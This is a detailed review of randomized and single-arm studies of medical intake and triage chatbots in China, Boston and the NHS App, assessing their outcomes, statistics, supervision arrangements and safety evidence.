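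The specialist therefore often sees an unfamiliar patient with no referral letter and has little time to find out what is wrong. At the Sichuan hospital that Chen and colleagues studied, a visit lasted about nine minutes. At the two hospitals that tested PreA, the first chatbot described below, visits normally lasted less than four and a half minutes. The doctor's report on the patient there gave only age and sex.

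Patients who use an intake chatbot in these clinics are already in the waiting room, unlike users of Limbic Access, so the chatbot is meant to give the specialist the information a GP's letter would have contained. A Shanghai children's hospital introduced an early, related tool in 2018, which recommends tests for a child to have before seeing the doctor. *Using artificial intelligence to reduce queuing time and improve satisfaction* describes a randomized trial of this software that recruited children in 2020 and 2021.

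### How PreA takes a history

PreA, short for "pre-assessment", is a chatbot that runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on patients waiting to see specialists at hospitals in Guilin and Gansu, in western China.

Patients use PreA on a phone and can speak or type. It asks about their symptoms, earlier illnesses and family history, usually over eight to ten exchanges. It then suggests one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. The developers hoped this would keep doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early.

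Finally, PreA writes a report with the history, possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment, and a short summary. In a hypothetical case, a lung specialist seeing a man with a three-week cough might learn from the report that he smokes, that his father had tuberculosis and that PreA suggests a chest X-ray. The specialist reads the report on the patient's phone, which stops doctors from copying the text straight into their notes.

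Patients, carers, nurses, doctors and community health workers from 11 provinces helped refine PreA. The developers also trained a version on 515 recorded consultations from rural clinics and city health centres, and it picked up the doctors' shortcuts. In 300 simulated cases, it failed to give a needed diagnosis 30% of the time and to suggest needed tests 39% of the time, and its tone was as unfriendly as that of some of the doctors. The Oxford researchers found that simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones, but the result is still a reason for caution if a service plans to train an intake tool on its own past conversations.

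### Results from 2,069 patients

From February to April 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients or their carers to one of three groups. One group used PreA alone, another used it with an assistant's help, and the third saw the specialist as usual. The analysis covers 2,069 people, with 691 in the first group and 689 in each of the others. They saw 111 specialists in 24 medical fields.

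| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 min | 4.41 min | PreA platform and hospital records |
| Care coordination (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 | Doctors' ratings |
| Ease of communication (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 | Patients' and carers' ratings |
| Doctor's attentiveness (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.36 | Patients' and carers' ratings |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.41 | Patients' and carers' ratings |

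The first three were the trial's main outcomes. Consultations were 76 seconds shorter with PreA. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading PreA's report beforehand, compared with 4 seconds for the usual one, so the net saving was about 65 seconds per patient.

Help from an assistant made almost no difference. Consultations with help averaged 3.17 minutes, and the data make a true gap of more than about 18 seconds unlikely. Most people could evidently use PreA on their own. But everyone in the trial could communicate by phone or had a carer who could, so the trial provides little evidence about people who would struggle most with a chatbot.

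Random assignment makes the time saving much easier to interpret than the non-randomized results for Limbic Access. The three PreA groups were similar in age, education, income and field of medicine, so healthier or more motivated patients are unlikely to explain the shorter consultations.

It is unclear which part of PreA saved the time. Doctors may have learned what they needed from the report, or the chatbot conversation, about nine exchanges long, may have helped patients organize what they wanted to say. Withholding the report for a random half of PreA users would separate the two effects.

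### Basu's objections and the authors' answers

Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, calls this one of the more rigorous real-world trials of its kind but raises several objections. The most consequential, in Basu's view, is that two of the three main outcomes are ratings by people who knew who had used PreA. The patients knew, and although the doctors couldn't tell whether an assistant had helped, they could see whether a report contained a full medical history or just an age and a sex. People who try something new and get extra attention may rate the experience more highly for that reason alone.

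Tao and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the patients. They reply that the ratings agree with the recorded times, that doctors' notes looked similar across the groups and that the control consultations were about as long as usual. The last point makes it less likely that doctors prolonged the control visits. But none of the three rules out an effect of novelty on the patients' ratings. The recorded time could also be biased, because doctors control how long a visit lasts and knew which patients had a PreA report. Basu still considers it the most robust of the main results, and that seems right.

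The comparison with an age-and-sex report also makes the care coordination result less impressive than it looks. Doctors rated how much each report helped them provide care, and a report with only two facts could hardly score well. Basu accepts that such a report fairly represents usual care. The result shows that PreA's report is better than almost no information, which is useful if that is what specialists have now, but not that it is better than a symptom checklist that patients fill in on paper.

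The paper describes the rise from 1.73 to 3.69 as a 113% increase. Basu objects that this percentage is arbitrary. If the same five answers were numbered 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the increase would be almost 270%. It is clearer to say that the doctors' ratings rose by about two points and the patients' ratings of communication by about half a point.

The headline result also leaves out the patients' time, though the paper reports it. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with PreA to save the doctor about one minute. Basu worries that tools like this shift work onto patients who already have the fewest resources, but the paper found shorter consultations at every level of income and education. People at these hospitals typically waited more than half an hour, so most of them probably gave up only waiting time. Patients who had to answer the same questions at home after a day's work would lose more.

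Basu also points out that the researchers set no safety outcome in advance. They did not systematically count how often PreA left out an important symptom, made one up or steered a doctor towards the wrong diagnosis.

Tao and colleagues trained software to tell clinical notes about PreA patients from notes about the control group. Its F1 score was 0.57, about what a coin toss would score on the sample of 576 PreA notes and 300 control notes. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting PreA's conclusions, though the evidence is indirect.

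If so, PreA may not have improved the doctors' decisions either. Of the 111 doctors, 72 called it useful for decision-making, and 63 of those 72 particularly valued its suggested diagnoses. Yet the suggestions had no detectable effect on the notes. The software could also have missed an occasional serious influence, such as a wrong diagnosis in one patient out of fifty, which would barely change the general pattern.

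A second comparison, between PreA's reports and the doctors' notes, has a similar weakness. PreA's suggested diagnoses agreed with the notes in 66.7% of cases, and outright disagreement was rare for history, diagnosis and tests (2.8% to 5.7%). In most of the remaining cases, the doctor had made no entry to compare. Because the doctor read PreA's report before writing the notes, agreement could mean that both were right or that the doctor had accepted PreA's mistake.

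Checking directly for harm would have been better, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Even if a check of all 1,380 PreA users had found no serious injuries, the true rate of serious injury could still have been as high as about 1 in 460.

The developers also have a commercial interest in the result. WeChat AI, part of the technology company Tencent, provided computing resources and technical support, and Basu reports that talks to license PreA are under way.

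### When a shorter visit is worse

The recorded length of a consultation doesn't show why it was a minute shorter. If the chatbot's report includes when the cough began, the doctor doesn't have to ask, and the patient loses nothing. But the doctor may also skip the follow-up question that would have revealed weight loss, or the explanation of how to take the tablets.

The risk is probably greater when visits are already short. Basu cites a review of 67 countries in which average consultations ranged from under 1 minute to more than 22 minutes. The PreA hospitals were already near the bottom of that range. Chatbot users in the Everyturn study got more than 40 minutes with a clinician, while PreA users got about three minutes.

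Patients rated doctors as more attentive in the shorter visits, which is some evidence that losing a minute did no harm. But these ratings can't show whether doctors left out questions they should have asked.

The value of the time saved also depends on how doctors use it. NICE's experts expected English clinicians to use it for better conversations. In China, doctors may have used it to see more patients. Tao and colleagues matched 80 doctors in the trial with similar colleagues outside it and found that those in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for the others. In an overcrowded hospital, seeing more patients could do more good than giving each one another minute.

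However, doctors were not randomly assigned to the trial, and PreA may not explain the whole difference. Each doctor saw an average of about 12 PreA users during the trial. Saving 76 seconds on each would free about 16 minutes, roughly enough for four extra patients if all 12 came on the same shift. If they came on several shifts, something else must have contributed. For example, researchers recruiting in waiting rooms may have ended up with busier doctors.

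### P&P Care: a trial in which everyone used the chatbot

Some of the same researchers published a companion trial on the same day. Li and colleagues tested P&P Care, a chatbot that discusses health problems with people in villages and urban neighbourhoods, suggests possible diagnoses and tests, and gives advice on prevention.

Local people helped to design the chatbot. In workshops, patients and health workers played the part of researchers, while researchers played patients who read poorly. In a pilot in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, poor connections stopped 6 of 10 people from finishing a consultation. Engineers then adapted the chatbot to slow and unstable networks, and only 31 of the 2,202 people who entered the main trial dropped out because of connection problems.

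The trial analysed 2,113 people in 11 provinces, all of whom used the chatbot P&P Care. It randomized only whether they were first offered short lessons on using it, including videos of up to 30 seconds on how to start a conversation. It did not randomly compare the chatbot with a doctor. The researchers had ruled out a usual-care group because primary care doctors were too scarce and were reluctant to let anyone record their work.

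Assessors read the conversations without knowing who had received the lessons, and scored each person's awareness of their health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without. When people rated their own awareness, the two groups hardly differed (3.79 and 3.72). Both groups rated their awareness higher than the assessors did, but the lessons narrowed the gap.

Because the main score came from the conversations, it may partly measure how well people had learned to talk to the chatbot. That skill would still be valuable, since many participants in the Oxford trial left out important symptoms, and a few short videos are a cheap way to try to prevent this. But the lessons helped people in rural areas less than people in cities, even though rural areas need such tools more.

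To compare the chatbot with ordinary care, the team collected 110 recorded consultations from clinics and health centres. Clinicians rated the quality of diagnosis at 4.13 on average for P&P Care with lessons and 2.86 for the doctors. This comparison was not randomized, and it probably favours the chatbot. Recorded consultations averaged about 260 Chinese words and conversations with P&P Care about 1,360, so the chatbot had far more opportunity to appear thorough. In 39% of the recordings, the doctor also examined the patient, for example by listening to the chest, and a transcript may not show what the doctor learned from this. Li and colleagues argue that the recordings may instead make ordinary care look better than it is, because the doctors who agreed to take part were probably better than average.

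### The reception desk in Wuhan

An earlier trial tested a chatbot on a simpler task, answering questions at a hospital reception desk. Patients might ask where to buy a mask, which department treats a swollen foot or whether to continue an antibiotic. Wan and colleagues built the chatbot, called SSPEC, and describe it in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024). They drew on more than 35,000 conversations between patients and nurses in Wuhan and Shenzhen. According to Yale Scientific, a university magazine, the trial took place at a hospital in Wuhan.

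Patients talked to the chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when its answer looked doubtful. According to *From general to specific*, a later article about the system, software searched each answer for phrases typical of uncertain answers, had a separate model judge the risk, and compared the answer with the hospital's own information. The software alerted the nurse if an answer failed a check.

Of the 2,164 participants, 1,080 used the chatbot with a nurse as backup and 1,084 spoke only to nurses. Satisfaction averaged 3.91 with the chatbot and 3.39 without it. Patients and staff had to revisit a question in 3.2% of chatbot cases and 14.4% of nurse-only cases, and negative emotion appeared in 2.4% and 7.8%, respectively. Scores for factual accuracy and safety were about the same in both groups.

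The difference in satisfaction may be less certain than it looks. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of such tools, notes that 20 nurses rotated between the two groups every four hours and that the analysis apparently did not account for this. An impatient nurse or a busy morning could affect the satisfaction of dozens of patients.

Politeness also explained some of the chatbot's advantage. In a comparison before the trial, a patient asked where the gastroenterology department was. A nurse replied that it was in Area B on the first floor and scored 2 for empathy. The chatbot gave the same location but also wished the patient a nice day and offered further help, and it scored 4.

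The alert system is more relevant to the safety of intake tools. It caught 34 of the 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful, and the other six went to patients without a nurse's review. It raised only two false alarms, and nurses had to step in about once in every 30 conversations. However, spotting a doubtful answer is probably easier than spotting a person in crisis.

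### Process outcomes and health outcomes

One of the chatbot's worst answers concerned a child who had started to wheeze and then suddenly had trouble breathing. The nurse sent the family straight to the emergency department and offered to warn the staff there. SSPEC expressed sympathy, suggested it might be asthma and directed them to paediatrics on the third floor. It mentioned the emergency department only later in its answer. Reviewers gave the nurse's answer 5 for safety and the chatbot's 1.

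An average can hide an error like this. If one answer among 1,080 scores 1 instead of 5, the average safety score falls by less than 0.004 points. The difference between the two groups in the trial was 0.03, and even that could have been due to chance.

Time, satisfaction and safety scores are process outcomes, which describe how a service delivers care. Health outcomes describe what happens to patients, such as whether they recover, suffer a complication or die. Process outcomes are quicker to measure and useful in their own right, since patients dislike having to repeat questions to an irritated nurse. But a chatbot can improve them without making anyone healthier, for example by giving a polite, complete answer that sends a child to the wrong floor.

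None of these three trials measured whether patients' health improved. The PreA trial also did not check diagnoses against an independent standard or track repeat visits and complications. Some newer research outside China also did not measure health outcomes. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's visit. They asked participants right after the conversation how prepared they felt, and clinicians rated the chatbots' work.

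The Sichuan experiment comes closer to measuring health. In June and early July 2025, Chen and colleagues randomized 12,498 online appointments, offering a chatbot before half of them, and followed the medical records of the 11,666 visits that took place. This chatbot advised the patient but, unlike PreA, sent no report to the doctor. Patients used it before 17% of the visits for which they had access.

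Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%. The share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. These changes matched the chatbot's advice, which usually included warnings about medicines but almost always recommended tests without reservation. If the offer affected only people who used the chatbot, their prescription rate fell by about 27 points.

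An effect that large would probably have been visible in the PreA notes, so PreA may have influenced treatment less. Tao and colleagues examined only about 300 notes in each group, many of them incomplete, so they could easily have missed a change of a few points.

It is unclear whether the Sichuan patients were better off. Fewer prescriptions could mean less unnecessary medicine, a known problem in China, or less treatment for people who needed it. Repeat visits within two weeks fell by 1.2 points, but this result was only marginally significant, and it was no longer even that when the researchers accounted for similarities among patients of the same doctor. Fewer repeat visits could mean that patients felt better, gave up or went to another hospital.

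Patients in Sichuan who had access to the chatbot were also less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. Among survey respondents, 84.5% of those with access intended to follow it fully, compared with about 90% of those without. Patients with access were also slightly less satisfied, the opposite of the PreA result. Only 13% of patients responded, so the survey is weak evidence. The results may differ because PreA gave the doctor and the patient the same information, while patients in Sichuan arrived with advice that their doctor hadn't seen.

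*AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) describes a registered experiment in China that compares ordinary intake with two kinds of AI intake, one of which also proposes a diagnosis and treatment plan. The researchers will examine whether the AI's reports distort doctors' decisions.

The hospital trials can't show whether chatbots improve access, because their participants had already come to the hospital or booked a visit. The PreA trial didn't measure whether people had chosen the right specialist. Someone with heartburn who had booked a heart specialist would still see that specialist, though the visit might be a minute shorter. The PreA and P&P Care trials also excluded people with "psychological disorders", so their results may not apply to Dana or to most people who contact a talking therapy service.

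A trial of health outcomes would have to be larger, but still of a feasible size. Suppose that specialists miss a serious illness in 2% of patients and a chatbot could halve that rate (invented figures). If everyone assigned to the chatbot used it, researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Sichuan hospital randomized more than five times that number of appointments in about a month. It would be harder to follow patients long enough to learn which illnesses their doctors had missed.

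## The Boston clinic study: intake by chatbot while doctors watched

A small study in Boston did follow patients after a chatbot took their histories, but only for eight weeks. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, an LLM-based system from Google, on people who had booked urgent primary care appointments. A doctor watched every conversation live and could interrupt it, but no doctor had to stop one for safety reasons.

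The paper came out as a preprint in March 2026. In October, Schaekermann (2026) announced a journal article on AMIE in a primary care clinic in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. It is the same study, as the journal figures in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) match the preprint's, including the 33 of 44 visits for which doctors found the transcript helpful. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the research, and many of the authors work at Google.

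### From booking to appointment

The clinic belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and scheduled 1,452 urgent visits between April and November 2025. 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 started a conversation with AMIE, 100 finished it and 98 went on to see a doctor as planned. Patients received $25 for talking to the chatbot, and the researchers doubled the payment when recruitment was slow.

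Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their appointment. It asked about the main complaint, then chose further questions based on the possible diagnoses and what information was still missing. It then summarised the history for the patient to correct and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Research staff emailed the transcript and a summary to the doctor who would see the patient. AMIE also drafted a management plan (tests, treatment and follow-up), but the researchers kept it for their own comparison and did not show it to the patient or doctor.

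### What the watching doctor could see and do

Seven internal medicine specialists shared the supervision, and none supervised a patient they were about to treat. The patient joined a video call on a computer and shared the screen so the supervisor could read the chatbot conversation as it happened. The supervisor helped with any technical trouble, then turned off their own camera and microphone, though patients knew that someone was still watching.

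The supervisor had to interrupt if any of these four things happened:

- The patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with the chatbot caused the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients, read all the transcripts to check that the supervision was working, and made no changes.

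In 100 completed conversations, no supervisor invoked any of the four criteria, but the preprint describes three cases in which supervisors stepped in to add or correct something. One asked more about a patient's symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. The journal version apparently counts more such cases, since Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one made-up statement and five conversations in which someone added clinical information.

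The first two cases matter more than the wrong date because a safe intake conversation's main tasks include ruling out an emergency and telling people when to go to hospital. In both cases, a doctor had to complete that work. AMIE and a supervising doctor therefore produced the clean record together, and nobody knows what it would have been for AMIE alone.

The stop criteria could also miss harm that appeared later. According to Hits Radio, a doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had made the patient anxious by listing cancer as a possibility. That conversation still counts as one without a safety stop.

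### The rule of three

How much reassurance does a count of zero give? Suppose that each conversation has the same chance *p* of a serious event, and that one conversation doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing no events in *n* conversations is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a chatbot caused a serious event in 1% of conversations, the chance of recording none in a study of this size (98 conversations) would be 0.99⁹⁸, or about 37%.

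When no events occur in *n* cases, statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. For small values of *p*, this is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and here it gives 3 ÷ 98, or about 3%.

At a rate of 3%, a service that handled 10,000 conversations a year would have 300 serious events. The true rate may well be far lower, but this study can't show that. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a serious event.

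Even the 3% limit depends on generous assumptions. One is that a safety stop is the same as a serious event, which requires the supervisor to recognise every serious event. Another is that AMIE was a single system. Because responses were slow, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations. They expected little loss of quality, but the limit for either model on its own is about 6%.

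The rule gives no limit for emergencies, because the study did not test AMIE on any. Clinic staff had already screened them out, and AMIE sent nobody to emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle emergencies in real life remains unstudied.

### How often AMIE named the right condition

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of the three then compared it with AMIE's list. The first suggestion was right, or very close, in 55 of 98 cases (56%). One of the first three was right in 73 cases (75%), and one of the first seven in 88 (90%).

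This is a good result for a chatbot that could not examine anyone or read their medical records. But the 90% is less useful than it sounds, because a list of seven conditions leaves doctors with most of the diagnostic work.

The comparison is also partly circular, like the one between PreA's reports and the doctors' notes. A test confirmed the final diagnosis in only 46 cases. In the other 52, the diagnosis rested on clinical judgement, usually by the doctor who had seen the patient and who may have read AMIE's list beforehand. AMIE did slightly better in the cases without a confirming test, but the difference could be due to chance, or those patients may have had more obvious complaints.

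### Management plans

Eight doctors, all co-authors, compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the treating doctors. Three of them rated each case on five-point scales, and the table uses the median of their ratings.

| | AMIE: top rating | Doctors: top rating | AMIE: poor rating | Doctors: poor rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 59 of 98 | 66 of 98 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
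| Plan: appropriate | 64 of 98 | 74 of 98 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Plan: cost-effective | 66 of 98 | 86 of 98 | 4 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Plan: practical | 73 of 98 | 91 of 98 | 2 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Plan: safe | 86 of 98 | 87 of 98 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the plans were similar in overall quality. Raters comparing the two plans side by side split almost evenly, preferring the doctor's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, but the doctors' plans had more top ratings on every separate measure. The p-values seem to include a correction for five comparisons, and without it the p-value for appropriateness would be about 0.02. The safety ratings look nearly identical, but the only two plans the raters marked down as unsafe were AMIE's. Two cases are too few to establish or rule out a difference in safety.

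To hide who had written what, the researchers cut the lists of diagnoses to equal length and had a Gemini model rewrite every plan in the same format, with two short steps each for tests, treatment and follow-up. The raters still offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The disguise only partly worked, and limiting each plan to six short steps may have removed some real differences between them.

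The doctors could examine the patient, consult the records and read AMIE's transcript, so the study did not compare a chatbot with a doctor working alone. The extra information helps explain why the doctors' plans were cheaper and more practical, since a doctor who has examined the patient needs fewer tests.

### What patients and doctors thought

Patients viewed AI more favourably after talking to AMIE, and still did after seeing their doctor. Most would have been happy to use it again. In interviews, some said the conversation was free of the intimidation and pressure they often felt in a clinic, much as supporters of self-referral chatbots would predict.

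Trust was weaker, with fewer than half of the patients thinking that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. They also rated its empathy and handling of their concerns lower than the doctors who read the transcripts did. Patients filled in the questionnaire after the supervisor had spoken to them, so some of their goodwill may have been for a doctor who had just answered their questions.

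The treating doctors returned questionnaires for 60 of the 98 visits, but for 16 of those they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. They found it helpful in 33 of the other 44 visits and somewhat unhelpful in 4. The 75% in the news reports refers to those 33 of 44 visits, which are only about a third of all 98. In 25 of the 44, the doctor thought reading the material had probably or definitely changed what they did.

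The researchers also interviewed the ten doctors who had seen the most participants. The doctors compared AMIE's reports to the work of a third-year medical student and found they could spend more of the visit checking the history and discussing what to do. Some disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice, once when the email arrived and again before the appointment.

### Without a comparison group

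This was a single-arm study, meaning every participant got the chatbot. Such a study can show whether a procedure is workable, how many people complete it and whether it causes harm often enough to be seen in 100 patients. The Boston results are encouraging on those questions, and starting a large trial without knowing them would have been unwise.

The Boston study can't show what would have happened without AMIE, so if a doctor says the transcript changed a visit, we can't tell whether the patient benefited. A randomized trial like PreA's could give half the patients AMIE and the other half a written questionnaire, then compare missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and return visits.

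The preprint goes too far when it says the study "establishes" that this use of AI is safe and feasible. The journal version is more careful. Hits Radio quotes it as saying the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told the station that the study can't show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision.

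### A doctor for every conversation

That supervision would be very hard to keep up in an ordinary service. Suppose that setting up the call, watching the chat and talking to the patient afterwards takes a clinician 30 minutes (an invented figure). A Talking Therapies service with 5,000 chatbot referrals a year would need 2,500 hours of supervision, or about one and a half full-time clinicians. Even if the chatbot saved 12.7 minutes per assessment, as Limbic Access appeared to at Everyturn, the service would still spend about 17 more minutes of clinician time on each patient. It would also need a clinician on duty at 11 p.m., when Dana opens the website.

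Supervision also took away some of what makes a chatbot attractive. Patients couldn't use a phone, because the supervisor needed to see a shared computer screen. Seven of the 114 people who started dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's procedure, and many others needed help getting started. People like Dana, who would rather describe their symptoms without anyone watching, might see no point in using a chatbot with a silent doctor on the call. Patients may also have behaved better and been more careful because they knew the doctor was there.

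Brodeur and colleagues describe several lighter forms of supervision. Doctors at the French company Alan rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. The team behind the therapy chatbot Therabot monitors its responses and contacts the user if one is inappropriate. In an earlier test with simulated patients, AMIE took the history but gave its diagnoses only to a supervising doctor. That might have spared the Boston patient the cancer scare.

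In the Boston study, AMIE's stated confidence rose as the conversations went on, whether or not it was moving toward the right diagnosis. Having doctors review only the conversations in which the chatbot is unsure could save a service more time, but in Boston they would often have checked the wrong ones.

Reading transcripts afterwards costs less than watching live, but some problems can't wait. Of the three interventions in the preprint, the one about the wrong date of an operation could have waited for the appointment, but the one about a possible emergency could not, because the appointment was up to five days away. Transcripts, like crisis alerts, protect patients only if someone reads them in time. Researchers could test this by having one group of doctors watch live while another reads the same transcripts an hour later, then counting the problems the second group catches too late.

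### Patients who already had an appointment

All the participants had an appointment before they used AMIE, so their access to care did not depend on it, and a doctor could correct a bad suggestion within days. A self-referral chatbot that makes the same mistake may send the person somewhere else or leave them thinking they don't need help.

The participants had also already overcome most of the obstacles that self-referral is supposed to remove. They were existing patients of the clinic who had a computer and an account on its website, and whose main language was English. The study's registration, republished on Syfrah, excludes visits to establish care, so new patients could not take part. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. The researchers also excluded pregnant women and anyone visiting for a mental health problem, the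 latter because they had not tested AMIE on psychiatric concerns.

Two people entered the study despite those last exclusions. The clinic had recorded other reasons for their visits, but their conversations with AMIE revealed that one wanted to discuss a matter related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. The researchers removed both from the study. Perhaps these patients found it easier to tell a chatbot than the person who booked the appointment, or perhaps the booking staff recorded the wrong reason. Either way, a service that restricts its chatbot to physical complaints should expect some users to bring up other concerns.

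## The NHS App triage tool: national rollout after a local pilot

The Boston clinic could screen out emergencies before patients used AMIE. England's planned triage tool will be available to anyone who opens the NHS App, so there will be no such screening. NHS England set out the plan on 4 July 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery* (2026).

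The tool is called My NHS GP, according to *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* in Pulse, a trade publication for GPs. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* says the tool asks about a health problem and adapts its questions to the answers. It then either directs the person to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care, or passes the details to a clinician, who decides how urgent the case is.

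If Dana opened the NHS App instead of her therapy service's website, My NHS GP would first have to identify that her bad sleep and her dread of meetings might be a mental health problem. Limbic Access doesn't need this step, because she would reach it through a service that already treats such problems.

### From 200,000 patients to everyone

NHS England plans to offer the tool to more than 200,000 patients within a year and to all app users by April 2028. The first 200,000 will be in London, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). NHS England doesn't appear to have reported any progress since July.

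Clow and Hope say in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* that three in four people in England have the app. That is more than 40 million people, so the first stage covers less than 0.5% of them. If that stage takes the full year, NHS England will have about nine months to reach the rest.

It is unclear how much the tool will decide without a clinician. In the pilot, according to HTN, a clinician reviewed a summary of each case before the practice phoned or texted the patient. Clow and Hope, who are directors at NHS England, wrote in May that triage "will include clinical review". But in their example of an invented patient with a four-week cough, the app asks him some questions and refers him for tests within minutes, and they don't mention a clinician. The July announcement also describes the tool sending some people straight to a service. If clinicians checked every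 case in the pilot, its results can't show how safe the tool is without those checks.

### What a shorter phone queue shows

The pilot took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients and four sites. NHS England reports that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% while patient satisfaction held steady. Pulse points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they sent online requests instead of phoning, or whether the practice had less work overall.

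A 29% shorter queue doesn't mean 29% fewer calls. When a phone line is nearly at capacity, a small drop in calls shortens the queue a lot. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one receptionist and calls arriving at random,

average number waiting = *ρ*² ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the number of calls per hour divided by the number the receptionist can handle. Suppose the receptionist can handle 20 calls an hour and 18 come in. Then *ρ* is 0.9 and about 8.1 people are waiting on average. If only 17.4 calls come in, *ρ* is 0.87 and the average falls to 5.8. The queue is 28% shorter, but the number of calls has fallen by only 3%. A real practice has several receptionists and a rush at 8 a.m., so these figures are only illustrative. An extra receptionist, or shorter calls, could also have produced the improvement.

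A shorter phone queue is still worth having, especially for people who can't use the app. But queue length measures demand on the phone line and can't show whether the tool sent people to the right care. That would require checking whether patients sent to a pharmacy later needed a GP, or whether patients told to stay at home later went to hospital.

There doesn't seem to be a published evaluation of the pilot. The 29% figure "has not yet been independently published", according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients*.

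A team led by the University of Oxford is evaluating AI triage at the same practice from March 2026 to August 2027, with £709,630 of public research funding. Patients seeking same-day care describe their symptoms in a text chat in the NHS App, which takes less than three minutes. The software, Visiba Triage, then sends the clinical team a summary that includes a score for how complex the patient's health is, based on their medical records. Patients with the same symptoms may need very different care, but current triage tools usually lack access to the records that would distinguish them. The university doesn't say whether Visiba Triage is the tool behind the 29% figure.

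The Oxford team will measure waiting times for same-day care, continuity of care and value for money, and ask patients and staff about their experience. The stated aims do not include measuring missed emergencies, though the researchers may still record them. The project ends only eight months before the national deadline.

A second study will finish sooner but won't measure what happens to patients. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for a nine-month evaluation for the Department of Health and Social Care, due by the end of January 2027. The team will review research, interview patients and staff, and hold workshops. They will also recommend a way to monitor AI triage, which could be very useful if it arrives before most of the rollout.

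*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 22 earlier studies of AI triage, none of which tested it on real patients in routine general practice. Nineteen used data from real patients in emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care but relied on written cases or interviews.

### Smart Triage, which already books appointments

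More than 200 English practices and groups of practices, with about three million patients, already use Rapid Health's Smart Triage, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. That is about 15 times as many patients as the first stage of My NHS GP's national rollout will cover.

Before Smart Triage joined the NHS App in early 2026, an appointment request through the app typically went to the practice's inbox, where a receptionist or doctor triaged it, with a target of 24 hours. Smart Triage assesses the symptoms immediately and lets the patient book. It offers an average of 61 slots, according to the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*.

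Rapid Health controls the clinical rules. Under its *Service Definition* (2026), a practice can choose which appointment or local service each triage result leads to, such as a same-day appointment with a doctor for "urgent" patients, but it can't change how the software assesses them.

The best-known results come from Groves Medical Centre, a practice in Surrey and south-west London that adopted the tool in October 2023. The consultancy Unity Insights evaluated the first few months, up to February 2024. Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, one of England's 15 regional health innovation networks, paid for the work. Health Tech World's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times with autonomous AI triage* (2024) reports these changes, among others:

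| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for an appointment booked in advance | 11 days | 3 days |
| Requests for a same-day appointment | Over 62% | 19% |
| Requests made by phone | 88% | 18% |
| Length of a GP appointment | 10 min | 15 min |

The software allocated 91% of appointments without any help from staff.

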